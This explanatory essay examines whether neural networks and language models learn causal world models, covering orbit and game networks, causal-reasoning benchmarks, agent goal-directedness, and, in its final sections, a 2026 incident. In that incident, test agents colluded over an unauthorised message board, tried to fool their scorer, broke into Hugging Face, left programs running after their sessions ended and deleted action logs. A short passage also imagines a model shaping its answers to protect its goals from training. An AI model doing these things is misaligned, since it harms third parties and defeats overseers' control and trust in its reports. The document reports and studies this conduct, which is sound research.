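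### Kepler or Newton?

Johannes Kepler described the planets' orbits as ellipses with the sun at one focus. Isaac Newton explained the ellipses by a force that depends on the masses of the sun and planet and the distance between them. Kepler's description is enough to predict an undisturbed orbit, but predicting what happens if something pushes the planet off course requires Newton's explanation.

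In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues trained a network on the orbits of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted new orbits almost perfectly. They then trained it further on a small number of examples to predict the gravitational force on each planet. Its force predictions were poor, although a network that already used Newton's law should have found this task easy.

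To find out what law the network was applying instead, they searched for a formula that matched its predictions of force. The correct law is

F ∝ m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance. For one sample of solar systems, the search found F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which makes no physical sense. It found a different formula for each of five samples. When they applied the same procedure to a program that received the true masses and positions, it recovered Newton's law every time.

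This test measures what a network learns easily from a few new examples, so a network could represent the force and still fail the test. *From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) therefore examined the network's internal representations and found that the network had only partly learned how positions were ordered along each coordinate, so it couldn't calculate distances accurately, let alone forces. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given the network a separate symbol for each. At the start of training, the symbols for neighbouring intervals were no more alike than those for distant ones.

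Liu and colleagues trained new networks on a simpler problem with one planet, giving them positions as ordinary numbers. They also added small random errors to the past positions during training, so that the networks learned to recover from their own mistakes. What the networks learned depended on how many past positions they were given. With the last 100, a probe could decode the size and shape of the ellipse almost perfectly, but the force less well. With only the last two, it could decode the force almost perfectly, but the ellipse less well.

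| Positions the network could see | Decoding the ellipse (R²) | Decoding the force (R²) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.998 | about 0.9 |
| 2 | about 0.9 | 0.999 |

R² is the share of the variation that the probe accounts for, so 1 is perfect. Two positions are enough for Newton's method because they show where the planet is and how fast it is moving. A long history makes it easier to fit a curve instead of using Newton's method.

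The network that could see 100 positions made better long-range predictions, because fitting a curve through many points reduces the effect of errors. Training for accuracy alone would therefore favour the less causal model. The difference should matter if a passing object knocks the planet onto a new orbit, because most of the 100 positions would then lie on the old ellipse, while the last two would soon both lie on the new one. Liu and colleagues expect a network that has learned the force to generalise better to unfamiliar cases, but call this speculation. They decoded the force from the network but did not edit it, so they have not shown that the network uses it to predict the next position.

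### Learning to experiment by watching

The networks for Othello, taxi routes and orbits all learned passively, from existing records. Passive data often can't show which of two things causes the other, as with the barometer. But someone who watches an experimenter can learn how to experiment, and then test which is the cause.

In 2023, Andrew Lampinen and colleagues trained networks to imitate an expert who first changed variables to find out which affected which, then used the results to reach a goal. The networks never chose an action during training. When later allowed to act, they could discover and use causal links that had never occurred in the training data. In a more complicated environment, the networks learned such strategies with help from explanations in ordinary language.

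This is consistent with the rule about passive data, because the recordings contained the expert's interventions and the networks also intervened when tested. Like the householder who tries both options after every change, such a system collects the missing information by experimenting in each new situation. This works when experiments are easy and safe, but it wouldn't help the doctor who has to treat patients in a new ward correctly from the start.

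### Running past the coin

CoinRun is a video game in which a character has to get past obstacles and monsters to reach a coin. In 2022, Lauro Langosco and colleagues used rewards to train a network to play it on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. When they put the coin elsewhere, the character still got past the obstacles and monsters, but it tended to run past the coin to the end of the level. The researchers called this goal misgeneralisation, because the network kept its skills but used them for the wrong goal.

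During training, reaching the end of the level and reaching the coin always happened together, so the rewards could not show which mattered. Moving the coin was an intervention that separated them. The network had learned how to move through the level but not what caused the reward. The experiment doesn't show whether it moved through the level using a world model or reflexes. Even a planner that knew exactly what each jump would do could have run past the coin if it had learned the wrong goal.

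By most behavioural definitions, the network was goal-directed in both kinds of level. The goal "reach the right-hand end" predicts its behaviour before and after the change, while "get the coin" predicts it only before. An observer who had watched only the training levels couldn't have told which of the two goals to ascribe to the network.

### Did these systems have models?

Herbert had no world model, and its designers supplied the causal knowledge behind its rules. The Sokoban network developed a partial world model without being explicitly trained to, and used it to plan. This is the strongest case against the assumption that model-free training produces a system without a model. The chess network also learned to look ahead, but its training targets came from a program that already looked ahead.

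The Othello, taxi and orbit networks had partial models, whose quality depended on the training data and on design details such as how a network receives its coordinates. A network's score on its training task was a poor measure of its model's quality, since the taxi network that found the shortest routes could not recover from a wrong turn. The CoinRun agent's behaviour alone does not show whether it had a model.

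Most of these models describe the state of an environment or how it changes, and the experiments don't test whether they include a causal graph. In Sokoban, a push visibly moves a box, so the direction of influence isn't hidden. The tests don't include a case like a lamp and a bell that always turn on together, where a system must know which one sets off the other. Lampinen and colleagues' networks did have to discover such relations, but they could experiment first. Nobody has yet shown, by editing a network's internal states, that model-free training gave it a causal graph that it used to handle a change it had only been told about.

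## Tests of causal reasoning in language models

A language model has no separate causal model built in either. Engineers train it to predict text and then to give useful answers. Unlike a Sokoban network, it can answer in words, so researchers have mostly tested its causal knowledge by asking it questions.

Test questions can come from any of Pearl's three levels, but a question's level doesn't determine how a model arrives at the answer. For example, "Would pushing down a barometer needle bring a storm?" is a question about an intervention, but someone who has read the answer can repeat it without thinking about interventions.

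### Three tests from 2023

Emre Kıcıman and colleagues tested language models on the Tübingen pairs, 108 pairs of variables such as altitude and temperature. Statisticians normally use these pairs to test whether a method can tell cause from effect using measurements, but Kıcıman and colleagues gave the models only the variables' names. GPT-4 chose the right direction for 97% of the pairs, 13 percentage points more than the best earlier method. The answers are facts about interventions, since changing the altitude changes the temperature and not the reverse, but a model could have memorized them.

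In CLadder, Zhijing Jin and colleagues gave models 10,000 short stories that describe a causal graph and some probabilities in words. Each story ends with a yes-or-no question from one of Pearl's three levels, and a program calculates the correct answer. For example, a question could ask whether someone would lower her risk of a migraine by not eating a banana. *RE-IMAGINE* (2025) says the test requires finding the causal concepts in the story and then calculating with them. GPT-4 answered 62% of the questions correctly, and 70% with a prompt that led it through the steps, compared with about 50% for guessing. Since the story supplies the causal graph, CLadder tests whether a language model can use a causal model it is given.

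In Corr2Cause, a model has to get from correlations to causes. Jin, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Can Large Language Models Infer Causation from Correlation?*, generated more than 200,000 items about systems of two to six variables with letters for names. Here is a typical item, slightly reworded:

*A, B and C are the only variables in a system. A correlates with C, and B correlates with C, but A is independent of B. Does it follow that A directly causes C?*

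The PC algorithm, a standard method of causal discovery, solves it in three steps:

1. Draw a line between every pair of variables.
2. Remove the line between A and B, because they are independent. This leaves A – C – B.
3. Work out the arrows. If C caused A or B, or if one of them influenced the other through C, then A and B would be correlated. They aren't, so both arrows must point into C.

The answer is yes. Suppose instead that A and B are correlated but become independent once C is known. Three graphs fit: A could influence B through C, B could influence A through C, or C could cause both. "A directly causes C" doesn't follow, because it is true in only one of them. The barometer is an example, with the needle as A, the storm as B and the pressure as C.

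Jin and colleagues scored the models by F1, which combines the share of accepted claims that were valid with the share of valid claims the model accepted. A perfect score is 1. The best of 17 models scored 0.33, GPT-4 scored 0.29, and random guessing scored 0.20. Only 21% of the claims GPT-4 accepted were valid.

They then trained models on the items. The best one scored 0.95, but its score fell to 0.68 when they reversed the alphabet, so that A became Z and B became Y, and to 0.55 when they reworded the claims. The model had apparently learned patterns in the wording as well as, or instead of, the rules for inferring causes.

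The untrained models may have scored low despite having the necessary knowledge. In *Prompting Strategies for Enabling Large Language Models to Infer Causation from Correlation*, Sgouritsa, Aglietti and colleagues (2024) asked models to carry out the PC algorithm one step at a time and gave them their earlier answers at each step. All five models they tested improved, and the improvement persisted when the researchers renamed the variables or reworded the items. The models could do more of the steps than their original answers suggested, but they didn't combine the steps unprompted.

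### Which of these tests have models now solved?

By 2023, GPT-4 had almost reached the maximum score on the Tübingen pairs. Current models also do very well on many questions about association and intervention if someone else states the question. In *ACED*, Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) let models request samples from an invented system, with or without interventions, and asked them yes-or-no questions about its probabilities and causal effects. Nine of 17 models answered at least 96% of the questions correctly with at least one way of organising their work.

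The original scores on CLadder and Corr2Cause come from models several generations old. *Causal Reasoning in Pieces* (2025) found that models trained to reason at length before answering, such as DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, did better on Corr2Cause. Current models would probably do much better than GPT-4 on both tests, but this is an inference from similar tasks.

The evidence about counterfactuals is less encouraging, though it is also out of date. *Better Think Thrice* (2026) cites a 2025 test called CounterBench, on which models answered formal counterfactual questions little better than chance. *Causes in neuron diagrams, and testing causal reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a smaller test of 25 puzzles about what caused a particular event. In one puzzle, events A and C both occur. C leads to E and blocks the route by which A would have led to E. Philosophers usually say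 that C caused E, even though E would have happened without C. When told to answer without stating their reasoning, Gemini 2.0 Flash got 14 puzzles completely right and o3-mini got only two.

| Test | What the model receives | Level of the questions |
|---|---|---|
| Tübingen pairs | Names of two variables | Intervention, though remembering the answer is enough |
| Corr2Cause | A list of correlations | From association to the causal graph |
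| CLadder | A causal graph and probabilities | All three |
| Yes-or-no questions of Chen and colleagues | Samples and experiments on request | Association and intervention |
| CounterBench | A formal description | Counterfactual |

The task in Corr2Cause is to find a causal model, so it doesn't fit neatly on any of Pearl's levels, which concern questions that one answers with such a model. *Causal Evaluation of Language Models* (2024) therefore puts causal discovery on a separate "Rung 0".

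### The causal parrots argument

In *Causal Parrots*, Zečević, Willig and colleagues (2023) argue that language models can give correct causal answers without being able to derive them. For example, a scientist can measure altitude and temperature in many places and work out which influences the other, while a language model can read on Wikipedia that temperature falls with altitude. Both reach the same answer, but Zečević and colleagues consider only the scientist's route a form of understanding.

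Their argument uses two causal models. One describes the physical world, in which altitude influences temperature. The other, which they call a "meta" model, describes a source of text, and its variables include statements such as "altitude influences temperature". Observing the text is therefore enough to learn the answers to questions about interventions in the physical world. They use this to explain why language models succeed despite the causal hierarchy theorem.

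Zečević and colleagues conjecture that a language model answers a causal question correctly only because the fact was in its training text and repeating it reduced the training error. To prove this, they would have to trace each fact to its source and show that the correct answer also reduced the error most. They accept that this is practically impossible, so they test how well models answer instead.

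A high score on the Tübingen cause-effect pairs may not mean much. One pair consists of the week in which a cow's milk was measured and the milk's protein content. It isn't obvious what a correct guess about such a pair would show, and the collection's creators don't guarantee that all its answers are right.

### Invented words and false premises

A model that can only repeat facts from its training text should fail when that text contains no relevant facts. Zečević and colleagues tested this with invented words. For example, they described a causal chain linking "Quab", "Blaong" and "Wahrg", and asked models whether the first link causes the last. They also took familiar chains, such as rising temperatures melting the poles and raising sea levels, and added real but irrelevant events, such as people walking faster.

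GPT-3 got none of the six questions with invented words right, and GPT-4 got all six. Without worked examples in the prompt, GPT-4 got one of the five real chains wrong, partly because it used outside knowledge instead of keeping to the premises. With worked examples, it answered every question correctly.

GPT-4 can't have read whether a Quab causes a Wahrg. Even if it has read that causes can form chains, applying that general rule to new words is more than repeating a fact. This counts against the strict form of the conjecture. However, there were only six such questions, and they are easy because the premises already state the causal links. A model can answer them without being able to infer causes from evidence.

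CLadder includes a larger check of the same sort, in which some stories agree with common sense, some contradict it, and some use meaningless words. *Emerging Synergies in Causality and Deep Generative Models* (2023) concludes from such checks that models memorise, but that this only marginally affects their reasoning performance.

### Has the model seen the test?

A model may also have seen the test items themselves during training. Kıcıman and colleagues tested for this by giving GPT-3.5 the first columns of the Tübingen table and asking for the rest. It filled in 58% of the missing cells correctly and completed 19% of the rows without a mistake.

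*Realizing LLMs' Causal Potential Requires Science-Grounded, Novel Benchmarks* (Srivastava, Nagalapatti and colleagues, 2025) did the same with well-known causal graphs that researchers have used as tests for decades. It found that models such as GPT-4 could draw every arrow in three small graphs when given only the graph's name and variables. For several graphs, the model could list all the variables when given only the name. This is stronger evidence of memorisation than drawing the arrows, because anyone who knows that smoking causes cancer could draw some of those. For one of these graphs, a larger one called Alarm, the model scored only 0.49 on the arrows, so it had memorised the list of variables much better than the causal relations.

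Newer checks also find memorisation of some graphs but not others. In *From Causal Plausibility to Causal Reliability* (2026), four large models named all seven variables in a version of Asia, a classic graph about lung disease. In *Schema-Guided LLM Verification and Conflict Resolution between LLM-Based and Data-Driven Causal Discovery* (2026), models recalled many variable names from only one of the graphs, the one for a dataset called Sachs. That paper bases its main conclusions on the other graphs, but notes that poor recall doesn't prove that a model has never seen them.

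To avoid this problem, Srivastava and colleagues collected four graphs that experts had published after the models' training data ended. A method that builds graphs by querying a language model had an F1 of 0.93 on Asia but only 0.54 on a new graph about Alzheimer's disease. Memorisation probably explains part of this difference, but the Alzheimer's graph is also harder, since the five experts who produced it often disagreed. A score of 0.54 on a graph that was not in the training data still requires some relevant knowledge, though the training data could have included the individual relations. Combining the model's answers with statistical analysis of data raised the score to 0.67.

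### Text as a record of experiments

One reply to the causal parrots argument is that text records the results of interventions as well as correlations. Laboratory reports, repair manuals and recipes describe what people did and what happened. The sentence "I pushed the barometer needle down and the weather stayed fine" is an observation for the reader, but it reports the result of an intervention. A system trained on such sentences has received interventional evidence about barometers, even if it has never manipulated one.

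Zečević and colleagues accept much of this. They say that encyclopaedias contain the results of the original physics experiments, and that people, too, usually recall that air is colder at higher altitudes without consulting measurements. They call a system causal with respect to a question if it correctly answers that question about an intervention, wherever it learned the answer. So the disagreement is mostly about whether knowledge from reading counts as understanding. If it doesn't, most people don't understand that smoking causes cancer, because they learned it that way too.

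How far a system's knowledge extends matters more for predicting what it will do. Text contains errors and covers only the interventions someone has written about. A model that has read about barometers may know what happens if a child jams the needle, but no text describes a machine built this morning. To find out how that machine works, the model would need to reason from evidence and choose what to try. It may have learned to do this from text too, since Lampinen and colleagues' networks learned to experiment by imitating records of experiments.

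### Choosing the experiments

Since 2025, researchers have built several tests in which a language model has to discover a hidden causal structure by intervening. A program generates a new structure for each task, so the model can't have memorised it.

*CausaLab* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave models measurements of imaginary crystals and asked them to predict another crystal's resonance frequency from its other properties, and to state which properties influenced which. In systems with six variables, GPT-5.2 predicted the frequency correctly in 92% of cases when it could only observe, but its causal graphs had an F1 of 0.47. When it could also intervene, its accuracy fell to 80%, while the F1 of its graphs rose to 0.80.

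A model can predict this well from a poor graph because of how the task is set up. Nobody changed the last crystal from outside, and the model had the values of all its properties except the frequency. So a formula that fitted the earlier measurements was enough, even if the model had the arrows between the other properties wrong. The network that predicted orbits by fitting ellipses succeeded in a similar way.

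Yang and colleagues also found that the models often stopped experimenting too early. The models used only about half of their permitted interventions in both successful and failed runs, and the failed runs ended with hypotheses that contradicted the models' own data. In systems with four variables, telling a model to check its hypothesis against the data raised its accuracy from 48% to 60%.

In *Active Causal Discovery Benchmark*, Deb, Shah and Krishnan (2026) compared language models with a version of the PC algorithm that chooses its own interventions. The algorithm's graphs had an F1 score of 0.43, against 0.32 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.23 for GPT-5.4. Randomly drawn graphs scored 0.24, so GPT-5.4 did no better than chance. Deb and colleagues present these figures as a calibration of the test, which they plan to revise because random graphs score so high.

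*Causal Discovery Bench* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) gave variables random names and asked models to find the direct causes of an outcome. Finding direct causes requires a controlled experiment or an equivalent statistical adjustment. Suppose a button turns on a lamp and the lamp sets off a bell. Pressing the button makes the bell ring, so a simple experiment would suggest that the button is a direct cause. To find that it isn't, someone would have to press the button while keeping the lamp off and see that the bell stays silent.

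When Liu and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the results of properly controlled experiments, it found exactly the right causes in 14 of 15 tasks. It succeeded in nine when the experiments left the other variables free to vary. When it had to design the experiments itself, it usually left the other variables free to vary or didn't test some of the candidate causes. Across 13 models, 94% of the traceable errors in systems with linear effects came from the choice of experiments rather than the interpretation of results.

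A wrong answer on these tests is weak evidence that a model can't reason about causes. Three models that never ran controlled experiments began to do so when the prompt contained a five-step procedure, and they then found exactly the right causes in 87%, 73% and 40% of tasks. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every task of that comparison without these instructions.

Examiners who see only a model's final answers can also credit it with discoveries it hasn't made. In one group of six models, the two weakest had gathered enough evidence to settle only 2% and 5% of the possible causes, but they still named exactly the right set in 13% and 33% of the tasks.

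### Answering questions and fixing things

A model that answers causal questions well may still fail to use causal knowledge when it has to act. Chen and colleagues tested this by adding a second task to their yes-or-no questions. In this task, the output of an imaginary greenhouse, data centre or hospital ward has dropped, and the model has 15 experiments to find the cause and recommend a repair. It can adjust about 25 controls, which have realistic names but randomly assigned effects, so prior knowledge is an unreliable guide. In some tasks, a model that relied on correlations would move a control in the wrong direction. A model passes if its repair achieves at least 90% of the possible improvement and it explains the causes well enough.

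GPT-6 Astra passed 43% of the repair tasks, GPT-6.1 Sol 32% and Claude Opus 5.5 17%. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed almost none, although it had answered 96% of the yes-or-no questions correctly. The repair tasks required the model to decide which comparison mattered, whereas the yes-or-no questions specified it. Liu and colleagues saw a similar gap when they showed Claude Sonnet 4.6 the complete causal graph and asked it only to estimate the size of each effect. The model didn't run a controlled experiment in any of 15 tasks, although the graph showed which variables it needed to control.

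A model can also be good at repairs but weak at answering the questions. GPT-6 Astra was the best at repairs, but it answered only 62% of the yes-or-no questions correctly in the set-up where Gemini reached 96%. That set-up allowed only four turns, so GPT-6 Astra's low score may reflect how it used them rather than what it could work out. In the repair task, models normally saw only their latest result and their own notes. When Chen and colleagues showed GPT-6 Astra the whole history, its pass rate rose from 41% in its first run to 56%.

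A successful repair doesn't prove that the repairer has a causal model either. Chen and colleagues wrote a simple program that ranks the controls by their correlation with the output, tries them out and recommends what works. It found a working repair in about 51% of tasks, compared with 53% for GPT-6 Astra, although the program had the advantage of keeping all its data in memory. The program uses trials in place of causal knowledge. This method fails when two independent causes each explain part of the loss, but even the best language models repaired at most 6% of those systems. When language models did find a working repair, they explained the causes correctly only 55% of the time.

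## Language models acting as agents: experiments and incidents

Researchers have also given language models tasks with a known best move and compared the models' actions with what they appeared to know. In 2026, investigators documented an incident in which models pursued a goal nobody meant to give them.

### Steering through a grid

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* describes an experiment with GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small model that OpenAI released for anyone to run. The model received a square grid as text, with symbols for walls, open squares, a player and a goal. It moved the player one step at a time and received the updated grid after each move. The grids ranged from 7 × 7 to 15 × 15 squares and from open spaces to mazes. The researchers generated ten grids for each of 30 combinations of size and wall density, and the model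 attempted each grid ten times.

The model's score was the share of its steps that lay on a shortest route. This share fell from 97% on the smallest grids to 79% on the largest, and from 100% in open grids to 67% in mazes. Rotating or reflecting the grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference.

In another version, the model needed a key to open a locked door on the way to the goal. It fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When the researchers removed the door but left the key, the model still picked up the key in 17% of attempts, and 75% of its wrong steps were towards the key. The researchers suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. An agent that chose each step only by its consequences would have ignored the key, which no longer opened anything. However, the instructions still explained at length how keys and doors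 work, which may have drawn the model's attention to the key.

### Does the model follow its own map?

The model might take a wrong step because it has misjudged where the walls are. To check what information the model had about the grid, the researchers recorded its internal activity at the end of the prompt, before it had written any reasoning, and trained probes to predict each square's contents from this activity. On 11 × 11 grids, a linear probe classified about 39% of squares correctly and a small neural network about 76%. The neural network rarely missed the player or the goal, but it labelled several neighbouring squares as each, and it often missed walls. Its best single guesses for the player and the goal were less than two steps off on average, even on the largest grids. This probe was more powerful than the ones that decoded the Sokoban network's plans, so it may have computed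 part of the map itself.

The researchers next calculated the best steps on the decoded map and compared them with the model's actual steps.

| Grid size | Steps that were best on the real grid | Steps that were best on the decoded map | Wrong steps that were best on the decoded map |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 × 7 | 97.3% | 90.1% | 48.3% |
| 9 × 9 | 95.2% | 88.2% | 42.4% |
| 11 × 11 | 84.1% | 77.3% | 74.2% |
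| 13 × 13 | 79.4% | 78.5% | 64.5% |
| 15 × 15 | 78.7% | 78.5% | 60.1% |

On average, 58% of the steps that were wrong on the real grid would have been right if the decoded map had been accurate. The researchers conclude that many of the model's failures came from a poor map rather than a lack of goal-directedness. But in open space, two of the four directions often lead towards the goal, so a wrong step has a fair chance of fitting an inaccurate map by accident.

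The model's steps also fitted the real grid better than they fitted the decoded map at every grid size. Of the steps that were wrong on the decoded map, 61% to 87% were right on the real grid, depending on its size. The model must therefore have used more accurate information than the probe recovered. It could have got this from the prompt, which still contained the whole grid while the model was reasoning.

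Editing the model's activity gave no evidence that it used the decoded map. The researchers moved the player or the goal, ran the model on the altered grid, and copied the resulting activity into its run on the original grid. Copying a single layer never changed the model's step in 456 attempts. Copying all the layers at once changed the step only at the text of the grid, which is much like giving the model a different grid, or just before the answer, which is much like copying the answer. Neither result shows that the model uses an internal map in between. By contrast, edits to the Sokoban network's plan changed its route.

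### Looking for a plan

The researchers also trained a decoder to predict the model's next ten steps at once. It predicted the first step correctly 41.5% of the time from activity before the reasoning and 66.5% of the time from activity after it, compared with 25% for guessing. It did worse on longer sequences, predicting the first five steps correctly in 7.3% of cases and the first seven in 3.8% from activity before the reasoning.

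Guessing each step independently would get five in a row right only 0.1% of the time, but this is a weak baseline because routes often continue in the same direction. A decoder could do much better using only the goal's approximate location. The results show that the activity contains information about later steps, but they are weak evidence that the model had worked out a route. It didn't need one in advance, because it received the grid again before each step.

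From the fifth step on, the decoder was more accurate when it used the model's activity from before the reasoning. Accuracy in decoding the map also fell after the reasoning, from 75% to 60%. The researchers suggest that reasoning shifts what the model's activity represents from its surroundings towards the next step.

### Unable or not trying?

The researchers had also tried a version in which fog hid squares until the player came near them. GPT-OSS-20B backtracked needlessly and headed for dead ends it had already seen. So did GPT-5.1-Thinking, a much stronger model from 2025. The researchers set this version aside because they couldn't tell whether the models lacked the ability or the goal.

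In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, Everitt, Garbacea and colleagues (2025) propose a way to separate a model's goal-directedness from its abilities. They define goal-directedness as the extent to which a model uses its abilities towards the goal it is given. They measure the relevant abilities in simple subtasks, calculate how well a model with those abilities could do on the full task, and compare this with how well the model actually does.

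Suppose a model has to find the tallest of five blocks using an unreliable ruler. Subtasks show that it can take repeated measurements, average them and compare the results, which would be enough to find the tallest block 90% of the time. Guessing would succeed 20% of the time. If the model measures each block only once and succeeds 55% of the time, it has achieved half of the improvement over guessing that its abilities allow:

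(0.55 − 0.20) / (0.90 − 0.20) = 0.5

A second model that was worse at averaging might also succeed 55% of the time while using its full ability, and it would then score 1. Maximum entropy goal-directedness would give both models the same score if they made the same choices, because it measures only how well a goal predicts behaviour.

Everitt, Garbacea and colleagues tested models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic on tasks with simulated blocks that required gathering information, mental effort and carrying out a plan. Most models did not fully use their abilities. A model's goal-directedness was fairly consistent across tasks and differed from its task performance. Prompts meant to motivate the models had only a moderate effect.

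Rajcic and Søgaard accept that this method could in theory deal with extreme cases such as a stone that "wants" cheese, since the stone's abilities are so limited that no behaviour could reveal more. But a model may also score low because it can do every subtask well but can't combine them, as happened with the steps of the PC algorithm. The score would then count a missing ability as a lack of effort. The method also doesn't show how the model uses its abilities, so a high score could come from planning or from well-learned routines.

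### Giving an agent a causal model

In their 2027 conference paper *When Do Causal World Models Help Modular LLM Agents*, Song and Cai tested whether agents do better when given a causal model. The agents were language models that coordinate several services, such as the payment and shipping systems of an online shop.

Song and Cai first explain why an agent that learns only from records can go wrong. As with Cheryl's bananas and migraines, a hidden factor can make an action appear to have an effect when it has none. For example, if staff mark an order as paid only after checking that the item is in stock, their records will show that nearly all paid orders ship. If an agent marks orders as paid without checking the stock, a smaller share of them will ship. Song and Cai prove that if the hidden factor has strength γ, and acting shifts its average effect by s, then predictions from records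 have an extra squared error of at least (γs)². The error can grow as it passes from one service to the next.

Their system, Causal Compose, finds causal links by treating the agent's actions as interventions and checking which services respond. To find all k links with probability at least 1 − δ, it needs about ln(k/δ)/(qr) trials per link, where q is the chance that a trial includes the right action and r is the chance that the system detects the response. With ten links, δ = 0.05, q = 0.5 and r = 0.8, that is 14 trials per link. The guarantee doesn't rule out false links, and the system accepts a link after a single positive trial.

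The table shows the percentage of tasks that agents completed in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household chores, and in two customer-service tests.

| World model given to the agent | ALFWorld | Retail | Airline |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.8 | 38.1 | 18.2 |
| Sequence-based, from records | 37.3 | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| True causal structure | 42.5 | 52.4 | 23.8 |
| Causal Compose | 49.6 | 54.9 | 39.1 |

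The true causal structure helped most in the retail test, where actions have clear prerequisites. In ALFWorld, it helped complete only one more task out of 134. In the airline test, it was less useful than the sequence-based model. In both customer-service tests, agents did worse with a causal model that lacked predictions about interventions than with no world model.

Causal Compose did best everywhere, even though it had to discover the structure that the other agent was given. But it also checks each proposed action for missing prerequisites, predicts the effects and compares them with what happens, so some of its advantage may come from this checking rather than from the causal links. Song and Cai describe most of the results as diagnostic comparisons, not precise rankings.

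The way the agent received the information strongly affected its success. In Song and Cai's customer-service test, highlighting the current goal raised the success rate from 45% to 75% with the true causal structure and from 45% to 60% with a discovered one, although the causal links stayed the same. In another test, which involved calls to software services, the success rate was 3.6% with the sequence-based model, 4.6% with a discovered structure and 5.7% with the true one.

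Simulations with known equations show more clearly when causal structure helps. Without a hidden common cause, the sequence-based model was almost as accurate as the causal one (errors of 0.043 and 0.040). With a strong hidden cause, the sequence-based model's error rose to 16.3, while the causal model's stayed the same. The causal model's advantage was smaller when the agent could observe something that closely tracked the hidden cause. For instance, an agent that can see the stock list is less likely to misjudge the effect of marking an order as paid.

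The agent without an added world model in these experiments was still a language model, which may have an implicit one. The results therefore show how much adding a causal model helps, but they don't show whether an agent can succeed without any causal model.

### A model that reasons about its own training

Suppose a language model in training writes, unprompted, that its answers now will shape later versions of it, and that it should choose them to protect its present goals. This reasoning describes a causal chain in which the model's answers affect its reward, the reward changes its weights, and the weights determine how later versions behave. But language models are trained on many descriptions of how training works, so the model might write such a passage without the reasoning affecting its choices. An experimenter could investigate this by telling the model in some runs that no training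 would follow. If the model then acted differently, that would be better evidence than the passage alone that expected effects on later versions had influenced its choices.

### Where the Hugging Face agents got their goal

In July 2026, OpenAI tested several models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent has to break into a program through a specified flaw and retrieve a secret string. OpenAI meant the agents to work alone, but Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt found that about 1,200 of them communicated through an improvised message board (*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributes the whole intrusion to an autonomous AI agent system.

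No human told the agents to attack anyone. Their instructions allowed them to exploit only the specified flaw and stated that other methods would fail. But perhaps 30–40% of the target programs were impossible to break into that way. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 93% of the tasks discussed on the board were among 198 that none of OpenAI's models had solved. Agents with impossible tasks began looking for ways to fool the program that scored them.

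Levine writes that another AI agent, not a human, supplied the goal of hacking the site. This fits many of the agents. One coordinator sent out hundreds of assignments, and nine of 30 randomly chosen agents had at some point received work that originated with it. Of 533 agents active on the board during the attack, over 90% quickly joined in. The agents invented the attack themselves, but it grew out of their attempts to pass the test, and that aim came from the task OpenAI had set. OpenAI also found that attempts to cheat by probing the surrounding system had increased during an earlier training run, which then reinforced them, so training may have favoured this kind of method.

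The goal of passing their own tests does not explain everything the agents did. Some risked breaking their own runs to gather information for the others, especially when they had little of their budget left. OpenAI believes the unauthorised communication began as a generalisation from training in which agents worked together. The independent investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training.

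The attack alone also left the agents' immediate aim uncertain. In July, OpenAI reported that the models had inferred that Hugging Face might host solutions to the tasks. After studying about 1,300 transcripts, largely with the help of AI, Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents mainly wanted clues about how the scorer worked. Many already had a way of producing the right flag. An agent looking for solutions and one looking for details of the scorer could both have broken into the same servers.

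### What the agents foresaw

After reading the paper about ExploitGym, agents concluded that the scorer would check how they had obtained the flag as well as whether it was correct, so they looked for ways to make a stolen flag appear legitimate. But OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check how they had obtained it. Many agents continued the attack for days after finding the right flag, even though this couldn't raise their score.

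A mistaken belief about what would earn a pass explains this behavior better than the actual scoring rule does. The agents acted like the mouse that goes to where the cheese used to be. A fixed habit explains the agents' behavior poorly, because they were responding to something they had just read.

Some agents set up programs that would start when they submitted their answers and send information about the scorer to the board after their runs had ended. Others considered deleting the record of their actions stored on their virtual computers. They correctly realised that this was only a copy and that changing it would not alter the record the scorer read, just as pushing the barometer needle does not change the weather. Some deleted the copies anyway, in case it helped.

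The agents' foresight also had gaps. They worked hard to falsify the record of their actions but apparently did not try to falsify their written reasoning, although a scorer with the full transcript could have read both.

The agents also learned a lot by trial and error. Some tried to crash their target programs to see whether the system would swap in easier versions that other agents had prepared. In another test, an agent ran a command that should have printed "REAL" and got back "SPOOFTEST", which showed that a method for faking results worked. Like the networks that learned to experiment by watching an expert, the agents could make up for missing causal knowledge by trying things.

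Upreti, Sypherd and Belle (2026), in *Agentic Cognitive Depth*, propose a behavioural test for such cases. An agent that repeats the same call after an error shows model-free behaviour, while one that identifies the type of error and changes strategy shows model-based behaviour. Many of the Hugging Face agents would count as model-based. But training could teach an agent which strategy to try after each common error, just as practice can teach a player rules that look like planning in the two-step task, so the test would be more informative with an unfamiliar error.

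### What the incident can show without a comparison

The incident shows that language-model agents can take up goals from one another and act for days on a false belief about consequences. It doesn't show how often this happens. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and the investigators chose most of the transcripts they examined because those agents had used the message board.

It also doesn't show which causes were necessary. To test whether the belief about the scorer kept the attack going, someone could tell one group of agents that the scorer checked only the flag and another that it also checked the method. If the belief mattered, the first group should stop once it had the flag. Wijk and colleagues couldn't run this test, because they had no access to the internal model behind about 95% of the agents involved.

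OpenAI later made one comparison, which found that the tendency to compromise infrastructure on ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold with the instructions and surrounding software used for ChatGPT. The behaviour therefore depended heavily on the setting. But the comparison changed several things at once, and a lower rate of attacks doesn't show whether the models that still attacked were planning or following learned patterns.

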